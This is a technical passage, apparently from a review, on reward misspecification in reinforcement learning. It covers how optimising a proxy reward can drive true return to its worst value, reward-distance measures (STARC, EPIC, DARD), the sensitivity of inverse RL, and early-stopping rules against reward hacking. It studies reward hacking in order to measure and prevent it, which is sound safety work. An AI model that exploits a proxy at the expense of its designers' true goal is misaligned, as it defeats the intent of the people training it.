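If the two rewards point in random directions, we can calculate how often the worst case occurs at a given angle between them. A 60-degree corner can rotate through 10 degrees inside a 70-degree wedge. The triangle has three corners, so at 70 degrees the worst case occurs for 3 × 10/360, or about 8%, of orientations. At 90 degrees the share is 25%. The average over all angles from 0 to 180 degrees is one third, as expected for unrelated rewards, because the action the proxy ranks highest of the three is then equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst under the true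 reward.

#### A negated reward

At 180 degrees the wedge becomes a full half-plane, and every corner that is best for the proxy fits inside it. The proxy is then equivalent to −R0, so its best policy minimises the true return and scores 0, whatever the shape of the polytope.

An agent trained on a proxy less than 90 degrees from R0 can improve for most of its training and still end at the same score of 0 as an agent trained on a reversed proxy, so the final score alone does not show which kind of proxy was used.

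#### Where the worst case is hard to reach

In the two-state environment, with the transition probabilities assumed above, the sharpest corner measures about 73 degrees. A proxy must be at least that far from the true reward to lead to the worst policy, so R2, which is 39 degrees away, cannot lead to it.

Blunt corners are typical of environments where the agent makes many separate choices. Suppose each state offers two actions and neither affects where the agent goes next. To produce the worst policy, the proxy would have to favour the wrong action in every state where the choice matters. In each of these states, the difference in reward between the two actions would then have opposite signs under the true reward and the proxy. The dot product of the projected rewards would therefore be negative, and the angle between them would be more than 90 degrees.

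The large random environments in the 30,400-curve experiment come close to this, because each action leads to much the same mixture of next states. Even with at most four actions per state, reaching the worst policy would require the proxy to rank nearly the worst action highest in almost every state. This may help explain why large falls were rare.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Neither a positive correlation between the rewards nor an angle of less than 90 degrees guarantees anything about the true return at the end of training. R2 has a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, measured as the cosine of the projected angle, and still causes a drop of 0.30.

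When there are many options, the worst case can occur at far higher correlations. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among 101 options, 50 good ones with a true reward of 1 and 51 bad ones with a true reward of 0. The proxy scores all the good options at 1 and 50 of the bad ones at 0, but it scores the last bad option at 1.01. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.98, an angle of 11 degrees. Yet the proxy-optimal policy always takes the overrated option, so its true reward is 0.

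The correlation is so high because it averages over all 101 options, and the proxy is seriously wrong about only one of them. The proxy-optimal policy always chooses that option. The polytope has 101 corners, and its projection onto the plane of the two rewards has an angle of at most 11 degrees at the overrated option.

Steepest ascent in this example first drops the 50 options that the proxy correctly rates as bad, which raises the true score from about 0.50 to 0.98. The path then turns towards the overrated option, and the true score falls to 0. A fall like this is easy to miss because a partly random agent would still score about 0.95 at an optimisation pressure of 0.99, the highest in the main experiment by Karwowski and colleagues. At that pressure, a difference of 0.01 in the proxy has little effect on the agent's choices.

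Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, which requires a positive correlation under some base policy, doesn't rule out this case either. If the base policy chooses at random, the proxy above easily qualifies. Their method for preventing reward hacking therefore adds a penalty, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes. The penalty grows as the agent's occupancy measure diverges from the base policy's, and its strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. This factor is 1 for an uncorrelated proxy, still 0.2 at r = 0.98, and zero only when the correlation is perfect.

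#### Sharp corners in longer tasks

Even an agent with few options can face a sharp corner, because in longer tasks the way the environment responds to actions can make the polytope nearly flat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives some reward to an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards the terminal goal. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward, M, but commits the agent to a very long stay in a third, common state. An agent that remains at the instrumental goal can average M/20 under the proxy, more than it would earn by pursuing the terminal goal. In the paper's geometric description, the agent chooses among the possible long-run shares of time in each state, and a slight change in the reward's direction is enough to select a very different policy.

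Suppose an agent pursuing the terminal goal spends 1% of its time there and 99% in the common state. It then averages M/100 under both rewards. If the true reward is M at the terminal goal and 0 elsewhere, the proxy differs only by adding M/20 at the instrumental goal, and the angle between the two rewards over the three states is about 2.5 degrees. But the proxy-optimal policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns a true reward of 0, the lowest possible.

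If the agent can also wait in the common state forever, its options form a triangle, with corners for waiting, staying at the instrumental goal and pursuing the terminal goal. Waiting and pursuing the terminal goal differ by only 1% in how the agent spends its time, so they lie in almost the same direction from the instrumental goal corner. The triangle's angle at that corner is about half a degree, well within a wedge of 2.5 degrees.

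## Reward distance and the sensitivity of a specification

In the instrumental-goal example, an error of 2.5 degrees in the reward led to the worst possible outcome, but in other environments an error of that size does almost no harm. The sensitivity of a specification is the normalised regret that a given error in the reward causes. Measuring it requires both a distance between reward functions and a scale for outcomes.

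A single choice among three actions is simple enough to work out in full. Suppose the true rewards are 1, x and 0. The smallest error that leads the agent to the middle action rates it just above the best one. The regret is then ρ = 1 − x, and the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward satisfies

sin θ = √3 · ρ / (2√(1 − ρ + ρ²)).

The first three rows below come from this formula, and the other two from examples in the previous section.

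| Environment | Angle between proxy and true reward | Final regret it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among three actions | 5 degrees | 0.1 |
| One choice among three actions | 30 degrees | 0.5 |
| One choice among three actions | 60 degrees | 1 |
| One choice among 101 options | 11 degrees | 1 |
| Instrumental and terminal goal | 2.5 degrees | 1 |

The direct way to find the regret is to train an agent on the proxy and measure its true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from failed training rather than a bad reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a designer prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. A distance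 between the two reward functions can be computed without training an agent. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for testing learned rewards when the true reward is available.

### Building a STARC distance

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. It is a family of distances, and Skalse and colleagues build each one in three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.
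2. Normalise. Divide the representative by some measure of its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference. A representative that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. Compare. Measure the distance between the two results.

The size can be the ordinary length of the vector, the sum of its absolute entries, or the difference between the best and worst return. The last step can use a straight-line distance or an angle.

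There are several ways to do the first step. The projection matrix M of Karwowski and colleagues is one, for rewards that depend only on the state and action. Another, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling (VAL), needs only a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. If V(s) is the return that this policy collects from state s, VAL replaces the reward for action a in state s with

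E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)] − V(s).

This is how much the agent gains by taking action a once before following the reference policy, compared with following it from the start.

For the one-state robot with γ = 0.9, VAL has the same effect as subtracting each reward's average. Under the true reward, (1, 0), choosing actions at random has a return of 5, so VAL adds 0.9 · 5 − 5 = −0.5 to each entry and gives (0.5, −0.5). The proxy (1, 0.5) becomes (0.25, −0.25). Dividing each vector by its length makes the two identical, so the distance between the rewards is 0.

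Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard version that picks the shortest representative, divides by its length and takes half the straight-line distance. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, this becomes a simple function of the projected angle:

d = sin(θ/2).

The reward distance runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically to 1 for rewards that rank them in reverse. It is 0.5 when the angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees and about 0.71 when the angle is 90 degrees.

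### Soundness and completeness

A useful reward distance should be small when optimising the proxy is safe and large when it isn't. Skalse and colleagues turn this into two conditions. Both concern an agent that switches from policy π to policy π′ without lowering its proxy return, so J1(π′) ≥ J1(π).

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all pairs of rewards and all such switches,

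J0(π) − J0(π′) ≤ U · (max J0 − min J0) · d(R0, R1).

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all pairs of rewards, at least one such switch has

J0(π) − J0(π′) ≥ L · (max J0 − min J0) · d(R0, R1).

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be 0 if each gives every policy the same return. Dividing by the range puts the loss on the normalised scale, so soundness limits how far the score can fall and completeness guarantees that some switch lowers it by at least a certain amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in any finite environment, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

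The proof of soundness uses the fact that if two rewards differ by at most ε at every step, any policy's returns under them differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Switching policies without lowering the proxy return can therefore lower the true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.2, or 2% of the one-state robot's range. The rest of the proof applies this bound to standardised rewards and converts the result into a share of the range.

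#### How large the constants are

The theorems show that U and L exist, but not that they are close together. For a single decision among three actions, with no later steps, we can calculate them from the triangle of occupancy measures, whose sides are √2 long. If the true returns run from 0 to 1, the projected true reward has a length between 0.71 and 0.82. When the angle is 90 degrees or less, the most harmful switches move at right angles to the proxy reward, so they lose at most 0.82 · √2 · sin θ, which is never more than 2.31d. Some switch always loses at least 0.87d, so here the distance predicts the worst loss to within a factor of about three.

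The bound is much weaker in the other two environments. With 101 options, the distance is 0.10 and the regret is 1, so U must be at least 10. In the instrumental-goal example, the distance calculated from the shares of time in each state is about 0.022, so U must be at least 45. Regret cannot exceed 1, so with U = 45 the bound is uninformative for any distance above 0.022. To conclude from a small distance that regret is low, we need to know how small the distance must be in that environment.

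#### Completeness is about some pair of policies

Completeness guarantees only that some pair of policies produces a loss, and neither policy has to be optimal for either reward. A large distance therefore doesn't mean that full optimisation will go badly.

In the three-action example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.1 and 1. Suppose a proxy assigns them 0.9, 0.01 and 0.91. This proxy is 65 degrees from the true reward, a distance of 0.53, yet C is the best action under both, so the final regret is 0. An agent that chooses C 98.9% of the time and B otherwise has a proxy return of 0.9, the same as if it always chose A. Switching to A would leave its proxy return unchanged but lower its true return from 0.99 to 0.

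Whether such a switch matters depends on how the designer plans to use the reward. An agent that reaches the exact optimum will choose C, but one that stops early or finds C unavailable may not. STARC distances cover all of these uses at once, so they can rate a proxy poorly even if it would have worked perfectly for the designer's intended use.

### Why EPIC is neither sound nor complete

Gleave and colleagues had already proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It canonicalises a reward by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

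R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. This removes potential shaping. EPIC then takes the correlation r between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − r)/2).

The random states S and S′ are drawn independently, so the formula does not depend on how the environment responds to actions. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately so that the distance would still apply if the agent were deployed in a new environment. As a result, EPIC cannot remove the second irrelevant component, reward moved between the possible outcomes of an action, because identifying it requires the probabilities of those outcomes.

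Because of that component, the EPIC distance can be close to 0 even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose each day is sunny or rainy with equal probability, whatever a robot does, and waiting always earns 0. Under the true reward, work earns 1,001 on a sunny day and −999 on a rainy one, an average of 1. Under the proxy, work earns 999 and −1,001, an average of −1. Always working is the best policy under the true reward and always waiting is the worst. The proxy reverses this, so the final regret is 1. But the individual rewards are almost the same, and with uniform distributions the EPIC distance is about 0.0007. A STARC distance averages over the weather first and compares (1, 0) with (−1, 0), which are as far apart as two rewards can be. Making the weather term larger brings the EPIC distance as close to 0 as we like, so no constant U can work.

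Gleave and colleagues do prove an upper bound on regret, and it is consistent with this example. The bound is

16K · ‖R0‖ · d / (1 − γ),

where ‖R0‖ is the length of the reward vector and K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies produce. With γ = 0.9, the bound in the weather example is over 100, while the whole range of returns is only 10. The bound is true but gives no protection, because it grows with the length of the reward vector instead of the range.

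EPIC fails completeness for the same reason. Suppose an agent earns reward only for taking one action in one state. The first reward function gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.1 if it moves on, and the second swaps these values. Whatever the transition probabilities are, both returns are a positive multiple of how often the agent takes the action, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically. Yet their EPIC distance is positive, so no positive L satisfies the completeness condition.

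Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. They argued that no distance could give one in every environment, because in some environments the agent's choices make no difference. STARC avoids this objection by using a separate distance for each environment, so a small STARC distance in one environment guarantees nothing in another.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* introduces DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which adds the transition probabilities to EPIC's formula but still doesn't remove differences created by moving reward between outcomes. It can also count rewards for transitions that never happen. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones have a positive DARD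 distance, although every policy earns 0 under both. DARD is therefore not complete in every environment, and the paper that introduced it does not prove an upper bound on regret.

### How well distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They limited each action so that it could usually lead to only about five of the 32 states, so that the choice of action would still matter.

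Skalse and colleagues generated 192 environments and drew 16 pairs of random rewards in each. They then rescaled, shifted or shaped many of the rewards at random. To get small errors as well as large ones, they moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the reward at each step.

They then calculated how strongly each distance correlated with normalised regret, averaged over the two directions of each comparison.

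| How the distance canonicalises | How it normalises | How it compares | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Length | Straight line | 0.618 |
| EPIC | Length | Straight line | 0.778 |
| DARD | Length | Straight line | 0.782 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | Length | Straight line | 0.856 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | Sum of absolute entries | Sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |
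| VAL without averaging over outcomes | Sum of absolute entries | Sum of absolute differences, weighted by transition probability | 0.876 |
| VAL | Not at all | Straight line | 0.146 |

The fairest comparison is among the second, third and fourth rows, which differ only in the first step. When both irrelevant components are removed, the distance accounts for about 73% of the variation in regret, up from about 61%. VAL did better than EPIC's method in 40 of the 42 combinations of the other two steps.

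The best measure, at 0.876, is not strictly a STARC distance, because it skips the averaging over outcomes. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by transition probability has a similar effect, since impossible transitions then count for nothing and unlikely ones for little. Without normalising, as in the last row, the distance mostly reflects the random rescaling.

All the normalised VAL distances are sound and complete, so they are equivalent up to constant factors. Their correlations still range from 0.707 to 0.873, so constant factors can matter a great deal in practice.

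The regret figures may contain an error. The appendix describes the worst policy in the second direction as the one that minimises the reward at the far end of the 16 steps, but it should minimise the reward at the current step. If the code did this, it used too small a range and overstated that half of the regret. Every distance was compared with the same figures, so the error probably would not have changed the broad ranking.

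*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from comparing successive designed rewards with a reference reward in simulated control tasks. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 in one set of tasks and +0.08 in the other, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on single tasks. The researchers sampled transitions from a competent policy, so the distance could not reflect errors in situations that only a bad policy reaches. They also compared only the best reward from each round, which left out the worst proxies, where a distance would be most likely to help.

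### Cliffs that an average hides

Even a correlation of 0.876 can give the wrong idea of what happens as a particular reward gets worse. Take the three-action example again and move gradually from the true reward to the proxy, giving the proxy a weight w:

R = (1 − w) · R0 + w · R1.

The true rewards of A, B and C are (0, 0.1, 1) and the proxy rewards are (1, 0, 0.9). With weight w on the proxy, the mixed reward is w for A and 1 − 0.1w for C. These are equal at w = 10/11, and A overtakes C above that weight.

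| Weight on the proxy | Angle from the true reward | Distance d | Best action | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 degrees | 0 | C | 1 |
| 0.25 | 16 degrees | 0.14 | C | 1 |
| 0.50 | 35 degrees | 0.30 | C | 1 |
| 0.75 | 55 degrees | 0.46 | C | 1 |
| 0.90 | 65 degrees | 0.53 | C | 1 |
| 0.92 | 66 degrees | 0.54 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 70 degrees | 0.58 | A | 0 |

The final score stays at 1 until the proxy's weight reaches 10/11, at an angle of about 65 degrees, and then drops abruptly to 0. A designer who tested a weight of 0.9 would see a perfect score and no sign of the drop.

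If Skalse and colleagues' 16 steps were applied to this example, regret under the true reward would be 0 for the first 14 steps and 1 for the last two. Their two-way average would be only 0.52 and 0.55 on those last two steps, making the worst possible outcome look middling, because choosing C instead of A loses very little under the mixed reward. The correlation between distance and regret within this run would be about 0.54. Regret may jump in any single run, but averaged over thousands of runs with jumps at different distances, it rises fairly smoothly with distance.

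#### Why the score moves in jumps

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, and each is optimal for its own region of possible rewards. Changing the reward within a region doesn't change the optimal policy, so the final score stays the same. Crossing a boundary switches the agent to another policy, which can have a very different true return. In the three-action example, the final score can only be 0, 0.1 or 1, except at a tie.

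*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives perhaps the simplest example. An agent on a line earns c times its position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Changing c from 5 to 4 doesn't change the best policy, but changing c from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses it.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves the general version. If every reward changes by at most ε, the optimal value of each action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). The optimal policy can still change abruptly, because when several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make any one of them the only optimal choice. An agent that had been choosing evenly among m tied actions would then shift (m − 1)/m of its probability to that action. At w = 10/11, an agent that chooses between A and C with equal probability scores 0.5, and the slightest change in w moves its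 score to 0 or 1.

The jumps that Xu describes are compatible with soundness, the property that small errors cause small regret, because they can be harmless. If two actions tie under the true reward, a small error may change which one the agent takes, but both are equally good. A harmful jump has to happen further from the true reward, where the tied actions are equally good under the proxy but have very different true rewards. In the three-action example, every proxy within 54 degrees of the true reward leads to C and causes no regret. Beyond about 55 degrees in one direction the agent chooses B and scores 0.1, and beyond about 65 degrees in the other it chooses A and scores 0.

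For a specification like this one, the distance to the nearest boundary beyond which regret is high is more informative than the average regret at a given distance. Finding that boundary requires knowing the true reward, or at least the likely alternatives to the proxy.

Xu also proves that an entropy bonus makes the policy change continuously with the reward, though it lowers the return somewhat. The change can still be steep. At a regularisation strength of 0.01, the true score in the example falls from 0.73 at w = 0.90 to 0.23 at w = 0.92.

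### Sensitivity when the reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an agent's behaviour the reward it seems to be pursuing. The algorithm needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour, for instance that people choose by the Boltzmann rule with a certain discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate used the standard STARC distance to measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when that model is slightly wrong.

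Assuming the wrong degree of randomness is harmless, because the algorithm still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Under the Boltzmann rule, for example, assuming twice the true value of α just doubles the inferred rewards.

If the discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, no reward distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination or stop at an inn on the way, and we add 900 to the reward for going to the inn and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the value of stopping stays the same, because 900 − 0.9 · 1,000 = 0. With γ = 0.91, it falls by 10. If an algorithm uses 0.9 when the true value is 0.91, the original and modified rewards will fit the traveller's behaviour equally well, even though they may favour different routes at the true value.

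Mistakes about the transition probabilities have the same effect. In the paper's example, a move to the right on a slippery grid goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each outcome, and another −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they fit the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where every move goes straight, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

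The results are worse still for small errors in the observed behaviour itself. If the model is continuous, as both the Boltzmann and the maximal causal entropy models are, no bound below 1 on the reward distance can be guaranteed. A very small reward and its negative both produce nearly random behaviour, so a slight error in the observations is enough to mistake one for the other. Requiring rewards to have a certain length doesn't help, because a large irrelevant component can make up the length, as the weather did in the EPIC example.

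The paper describes rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, but by its own formula the angle between them is 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are at a distance of 0.71. The theorems on discounting and transitions are therefore slightly weaker than the text suggests. An error of 60 degrees can still produce the worst outcome in a choice among three actions.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee. The traveller's two rewards differ by about a thousand to shift one decision by ten, and few people have preferences like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out implausible rewards in advance might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward isn't ruled out too. There is also some evidence that the problem is manageable. In experiments they cite by Chan and colleagues (2021), wrong models of behaviour caused large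 errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

A large distance also doesn't always mean high regret. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in environments with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that share all their optimal policies but rank other policies differently. An algorithm that learns from an optimal agent may therefore infer a reward some distance from the true one. Optimising the inferred reward in the same environment still causes no regret. The error leads to regret if the environment changes and the old optimum is no longer available, as when state A became unreachable.

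## Stopping before the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule that stops training before the true return can start to fall. To use it, the designer needs an upper bound θ on the projected angle between the proxy and true rewards, but does not need to know the true reward itself.

### The stopping rule

Training moves the agent through a series of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, with occupancy measures η₀, η₁, η₂. Before each step, the designer works out how much proxy return the step would gain per unit of distance. Training stops at πᵢ if

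(J1(πᵢ₊₁) − J1(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖MR1‖,

where ‖ ‖ denotes length and MR1 is the projected proxy. Under steepest ascent, the left-hand side starts at ‖MR1‖, its highest possible value, and shrinks each time the path turns along the surface of the polytope. With θ = 30 degrees, training stops once the gain per unit of distance falls below half its starting rate. With θ = 0 it continues to the proxy optimum, and with θ = 90 degrees it stops at the first turn.

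The rule rests on a theorem about any two policies, A and B. Some reward within θ of the proxy gives A a higher return than B if and only if the step from A to B falls below the threshold.

To prove this, let d be the difference between the two occupancy measures and α the angle between d and the projected proxy. The step gains a proxy return of ‖d‖ · ‖MR1‖ · cos α, so the stopping condition simplifies to cos α < sin θ, or α + θ > 90 degrees. Every reward within θ of the proxy makes an angle of at most α + θ with d. If α + θ is at most 90 degrees, the step cannot lower the return under any of these rewards. If it is larger, rotating the proxy away from d by up to θ produces a reward more than 90 degrees from d, and the step lowers the return under that reward.

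The paper allows θ to be as large as 180 degrees, but the theorem fails above 90. At 180 degrees the true reward could be −R1, so any step that raises the proxy return might lower the true return. Yet sin θ is 0 again at that angle, so training would never stop early.

The theorem doesn't depend on the path training takes, so the guarantee also holds for algorithms that only roughly follow steepest ascent. Training along an irregular path may stop at a worse policy, but the true return still won't fall before then.

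#### Two errors in the published version

The inequality in the paper's pseudocode is reversed. The printed procedure continues while the gain per unit of distance is at most sin θ times the length of the reward. For a projected reward and θ below 90 degrees, the first step from a random policy gains more than that, so the procedure would stop immediately and return the random policy. The code behind the experiments was presumably correct, because some runs in the paper's three-state example continue to the end.

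The stopping point does not always have the best worst-case true return on the path, although Karwowski and colleagues state that it does. A further step can lower the return under one possible true reward while raising the lowest return, which occurs under another. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with proxy rewards of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and θ is 15 degrees. Steepest ascent stops when the agent takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 40%. Moving on to 72% and 28% would raise the worst-case gain over random choice by about 2%.

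The paper has a separate method for finding the policy with the best worst-case true return. It splits a policy's position in the polytope into a distance along the proxy's direction and a distance perpendicular to it. The best policy maximises the first distance minus tan θ times the second.

### The rule on two small examples

In the example with three actions, fully optimising the proxy leads to the worst action, which has a true score of 0. The projected angle is 70 degrees, so the threshold is 94% of the starting rate. Steepest ascent from random choice first reduces the probability of action B to zero, leaving the agent choosing A 53% of the time and C 47%. The next step, from C towards A, would raise the proxy at only 9% of the starting rate, so training stops with the true score at its peak of 0.47.

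The drop height is now 0, but the regret is still 0.53. Stopping early removes the fall without making the peak any higher.

In the two-state environment, with the transition probabilities assumed earlier, the stopping point is sensitive to the bound θ. With θ set to the exact angle of 39 degrees for the proxy R2, training stops at a true score of 0.69, before the score falls to 0.39. The proxy R1 is 15.2 degrees from the true reward, and with θ set to that angle, training correctly continues to a score of 1. If the designer had set θ to 16 degrees, an overestimate of less than one degree, training on R1 would have stopped at 0.78, short of the best score by more than a fifth of the range.

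### The trials

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same environments as their main experiment, using partly random policies to approximate steepest ascent. No drop in true return remained in any run. This confirms that the approximation works, but the theorem already guarantees no drop when θ is a valid bound, and the trials appear to have used the exact angle between each proxy and its true reward, which a designer wouldn't know.

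The loss of true return from using the rule was surprisingly large. The table shows the results for maximal causal entropy, and the averages for Boltzmann policies were within about two percentage points of those.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Gridworld, path rewards | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Gridworld, terminal rewards | 29% | 21% | 21% |
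| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

The paper doesn't say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of the range between the worst and best true return, the rule lost an average of about 26% of the range over all the curves. The average drop in the follow-up experiments was no more than about 3%, so the rule usually lost far more true return than the drop it prevented.

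Losses in the random environments varied widely around the average. Half of those runs lost almost nothing, but a quarter lost about 15% or more, and the worst lost nearly everything. Losses were generally smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The rule sacrifices return because it guards against every reward within θ of the proxy. When training stops, the next step would lower the return under at least one of these rewards but usually raise it under most of the others. If the true reward is one under which the return would rise, stopping only loses return.

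#### When stopping helped

Some losses were negative, which means that the agent ended with a higher true return than full training would have given it. This can happen only if the full curve falls. The loss compares the stopping point with the end of the full curve, so it can be split into two parts:

loss = (peak score − score at stopping) − drop height.

Stopping helps when the fall in true return it avoids is larger than the rise it misses. This was true of at most about a quarter of the runs in every environment.

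Karwowski and colleagues fitted a straight line to the runs that had a drop without the rule:

loss = 0.388 − 1.863 × drop height.

On this line, a run with a tiny drop loses about 39% by stopping early, and stopping early helps only if the drop would have been larger than about 0.21. If the drops follow the exponential distribution estimated earlier, with a mean of 0.07, only about one curve in a hundred falls that far. The prediction is also rough because drop height explains just 23% of the variation in loss. Above a drop of 0.45, the line can't be right because it predicts gains larger than the drop.

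A drop height of 0 is a poor goal on its own, because an untrained agent that acts at random also has a drop height of 0. Anyone testing a stopping rule should report the drop height, the final score, and the score that full training would have reached.

#### Does it stop too early to be useful?

One commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' online summary predicted that the rule would stop "so early as to be useless". In the commenter's example, an agent playing Mario earns proxy reward for moving right. A character controlled by random button presses never reaches a pit, so early training makes it more likely to fall into one. A reward for falling into pits would therefore rise at first, then drop once the agent learned to jump. To rule out any such drop, training would have to stop before the first obstacle.

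Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle rules out rewards as perverse as this one. That is right if the bound is tight enough, but the worry was reasonable, because there were losses in the trials even with exact angles.

A third commenter pointed out that training reaches a face of the polytope when the probability of just one action hits zero. If training stops soon afterwards, the agent still behaves quite randomly. Its expected true return won't have fallen, but individual runs can go badly.

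### Approximation or generalisation?

John Wentworth aimed the earlier objection, that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation, at the stopping rule. He argues that a bound on the angle assumes the proxy is a good approximation to begin with. For example, Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they made produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The nail count may have been a sensible measure of ordinary production, but it became worthless once factories made nails only to be counted.

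Wentworth argues that if a proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, optimising it loses at most 2ε of true value, so a disaster requires a large proxy error for at least one option.

The argument is sound, but ε has to bound the error in the whole return. If the reward at each step is wrong by up to ε, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), as in the soundness proof, or 200ε at γ = 0.99. In long tasks, a proxy that looks accurate at every step can therefore still lead to a very poor policy.

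#### One large overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general bound that shows which errors matter:

regret ≤ minₓ (shortfall of x + underestimate of x) + maxₓ (overestimate of x).

Here x can be any option. Its shortfall is how much worse it is than the best option, and the other two terms are errors in its proxy value. The first part is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy doesn't badly underrate, but the second is small only if the proxy doesn't badly overrate any option. If no error is larger than ε, each part is at most ε, which gives Wentworth's 2ε.

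In the earlier example with 101 options, the proxy gives one worthless option a value of 1.01, just above the value of 1 it gives each of the 50 good options. The first part of the bound is −0.01 and the second is 1.01, so the bound is 1, which is also the actual regret. The regret is this large even though the other 100 values are all correct.

Buckman and colleagues studied agents that learn from a fixed set of past data. When there are far more possible policies than data, an agent is likely to overrate some of them, and because good policies are rare, the one it picks will probably be bad. To counter this, they subtract a penalty from each policy's estimated value based on how uncertain the estimate is. A full penalty removes the second part of the bound, but it also makes the agent underrate good policies that the data hardly cover.

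### What a bound on the angle covers

The angle can be small even when the proxy is far from the true reward on some options. The proxy with 101 options is only 11 degrees from the true reward, despite an error of 1.01 on one option. With θ set to 11 degrees, steepest ascent drops the 50 options that the proxy correctly rates as bad and then stops at a true score of 0.98, whereas full optimisation would have ended at 0. So the rule can prevent the kind of failure that Wentworth describes, if θ is set to account for the error.

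Such a θ is hard to get. In the three-action example, suppose that A is a trick nobody has tried, such as making tiny nails, and that the designer has seen agents choose only between B and C. The proxy ranks B and C correctly, and because there are only two actions to compare, its correlation with the true reward is perfect. A designer who took this as evidence that θ is 0 would let training run to A, the worst action. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is too small, the true return can fall as badly as it would with no stopping rule.

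One of the researchers defended the angle in the discussion, arguing that it gives every state-action pair equal weight. A small angle therefore means that the rewards agree across most situations, including ones no agent has visited, so a bound on it already gives some information about generalisation. This is a fair answer to the claim that the theorem ignores new situations, but the difficulty then becomes determining θ, which the designer cannot measure using familiar behaviour alone.

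#### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from what a designer can observe, the correlation r between the two rewards under a base policy. They reject definitions that limit the error everywhere, because in many realistic cases the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on their work with a bound on the improvement in true return over the base policy:

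improvement ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Here g is the gain in proxy return, χ² measures how far the occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's, and both returns are in standard deviations of reward under the base policy. If r = cos θ, this expression is cos θ times the distance forward minus sin θ times the distance sideways, the same trade-off as in the worst-case method of Karwowski and colleagues. But this expression weights each state-action pair according to how often the base policy visits it.

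This makes r easier to estimate than θ, but the bound applies only to policies that stick to things the base policy sometimes does. The true reward for any other behavior could take any value. In the nail example, the bound does not cover A, so an agent that relies on it must never try A, even though A might have been an improvement.

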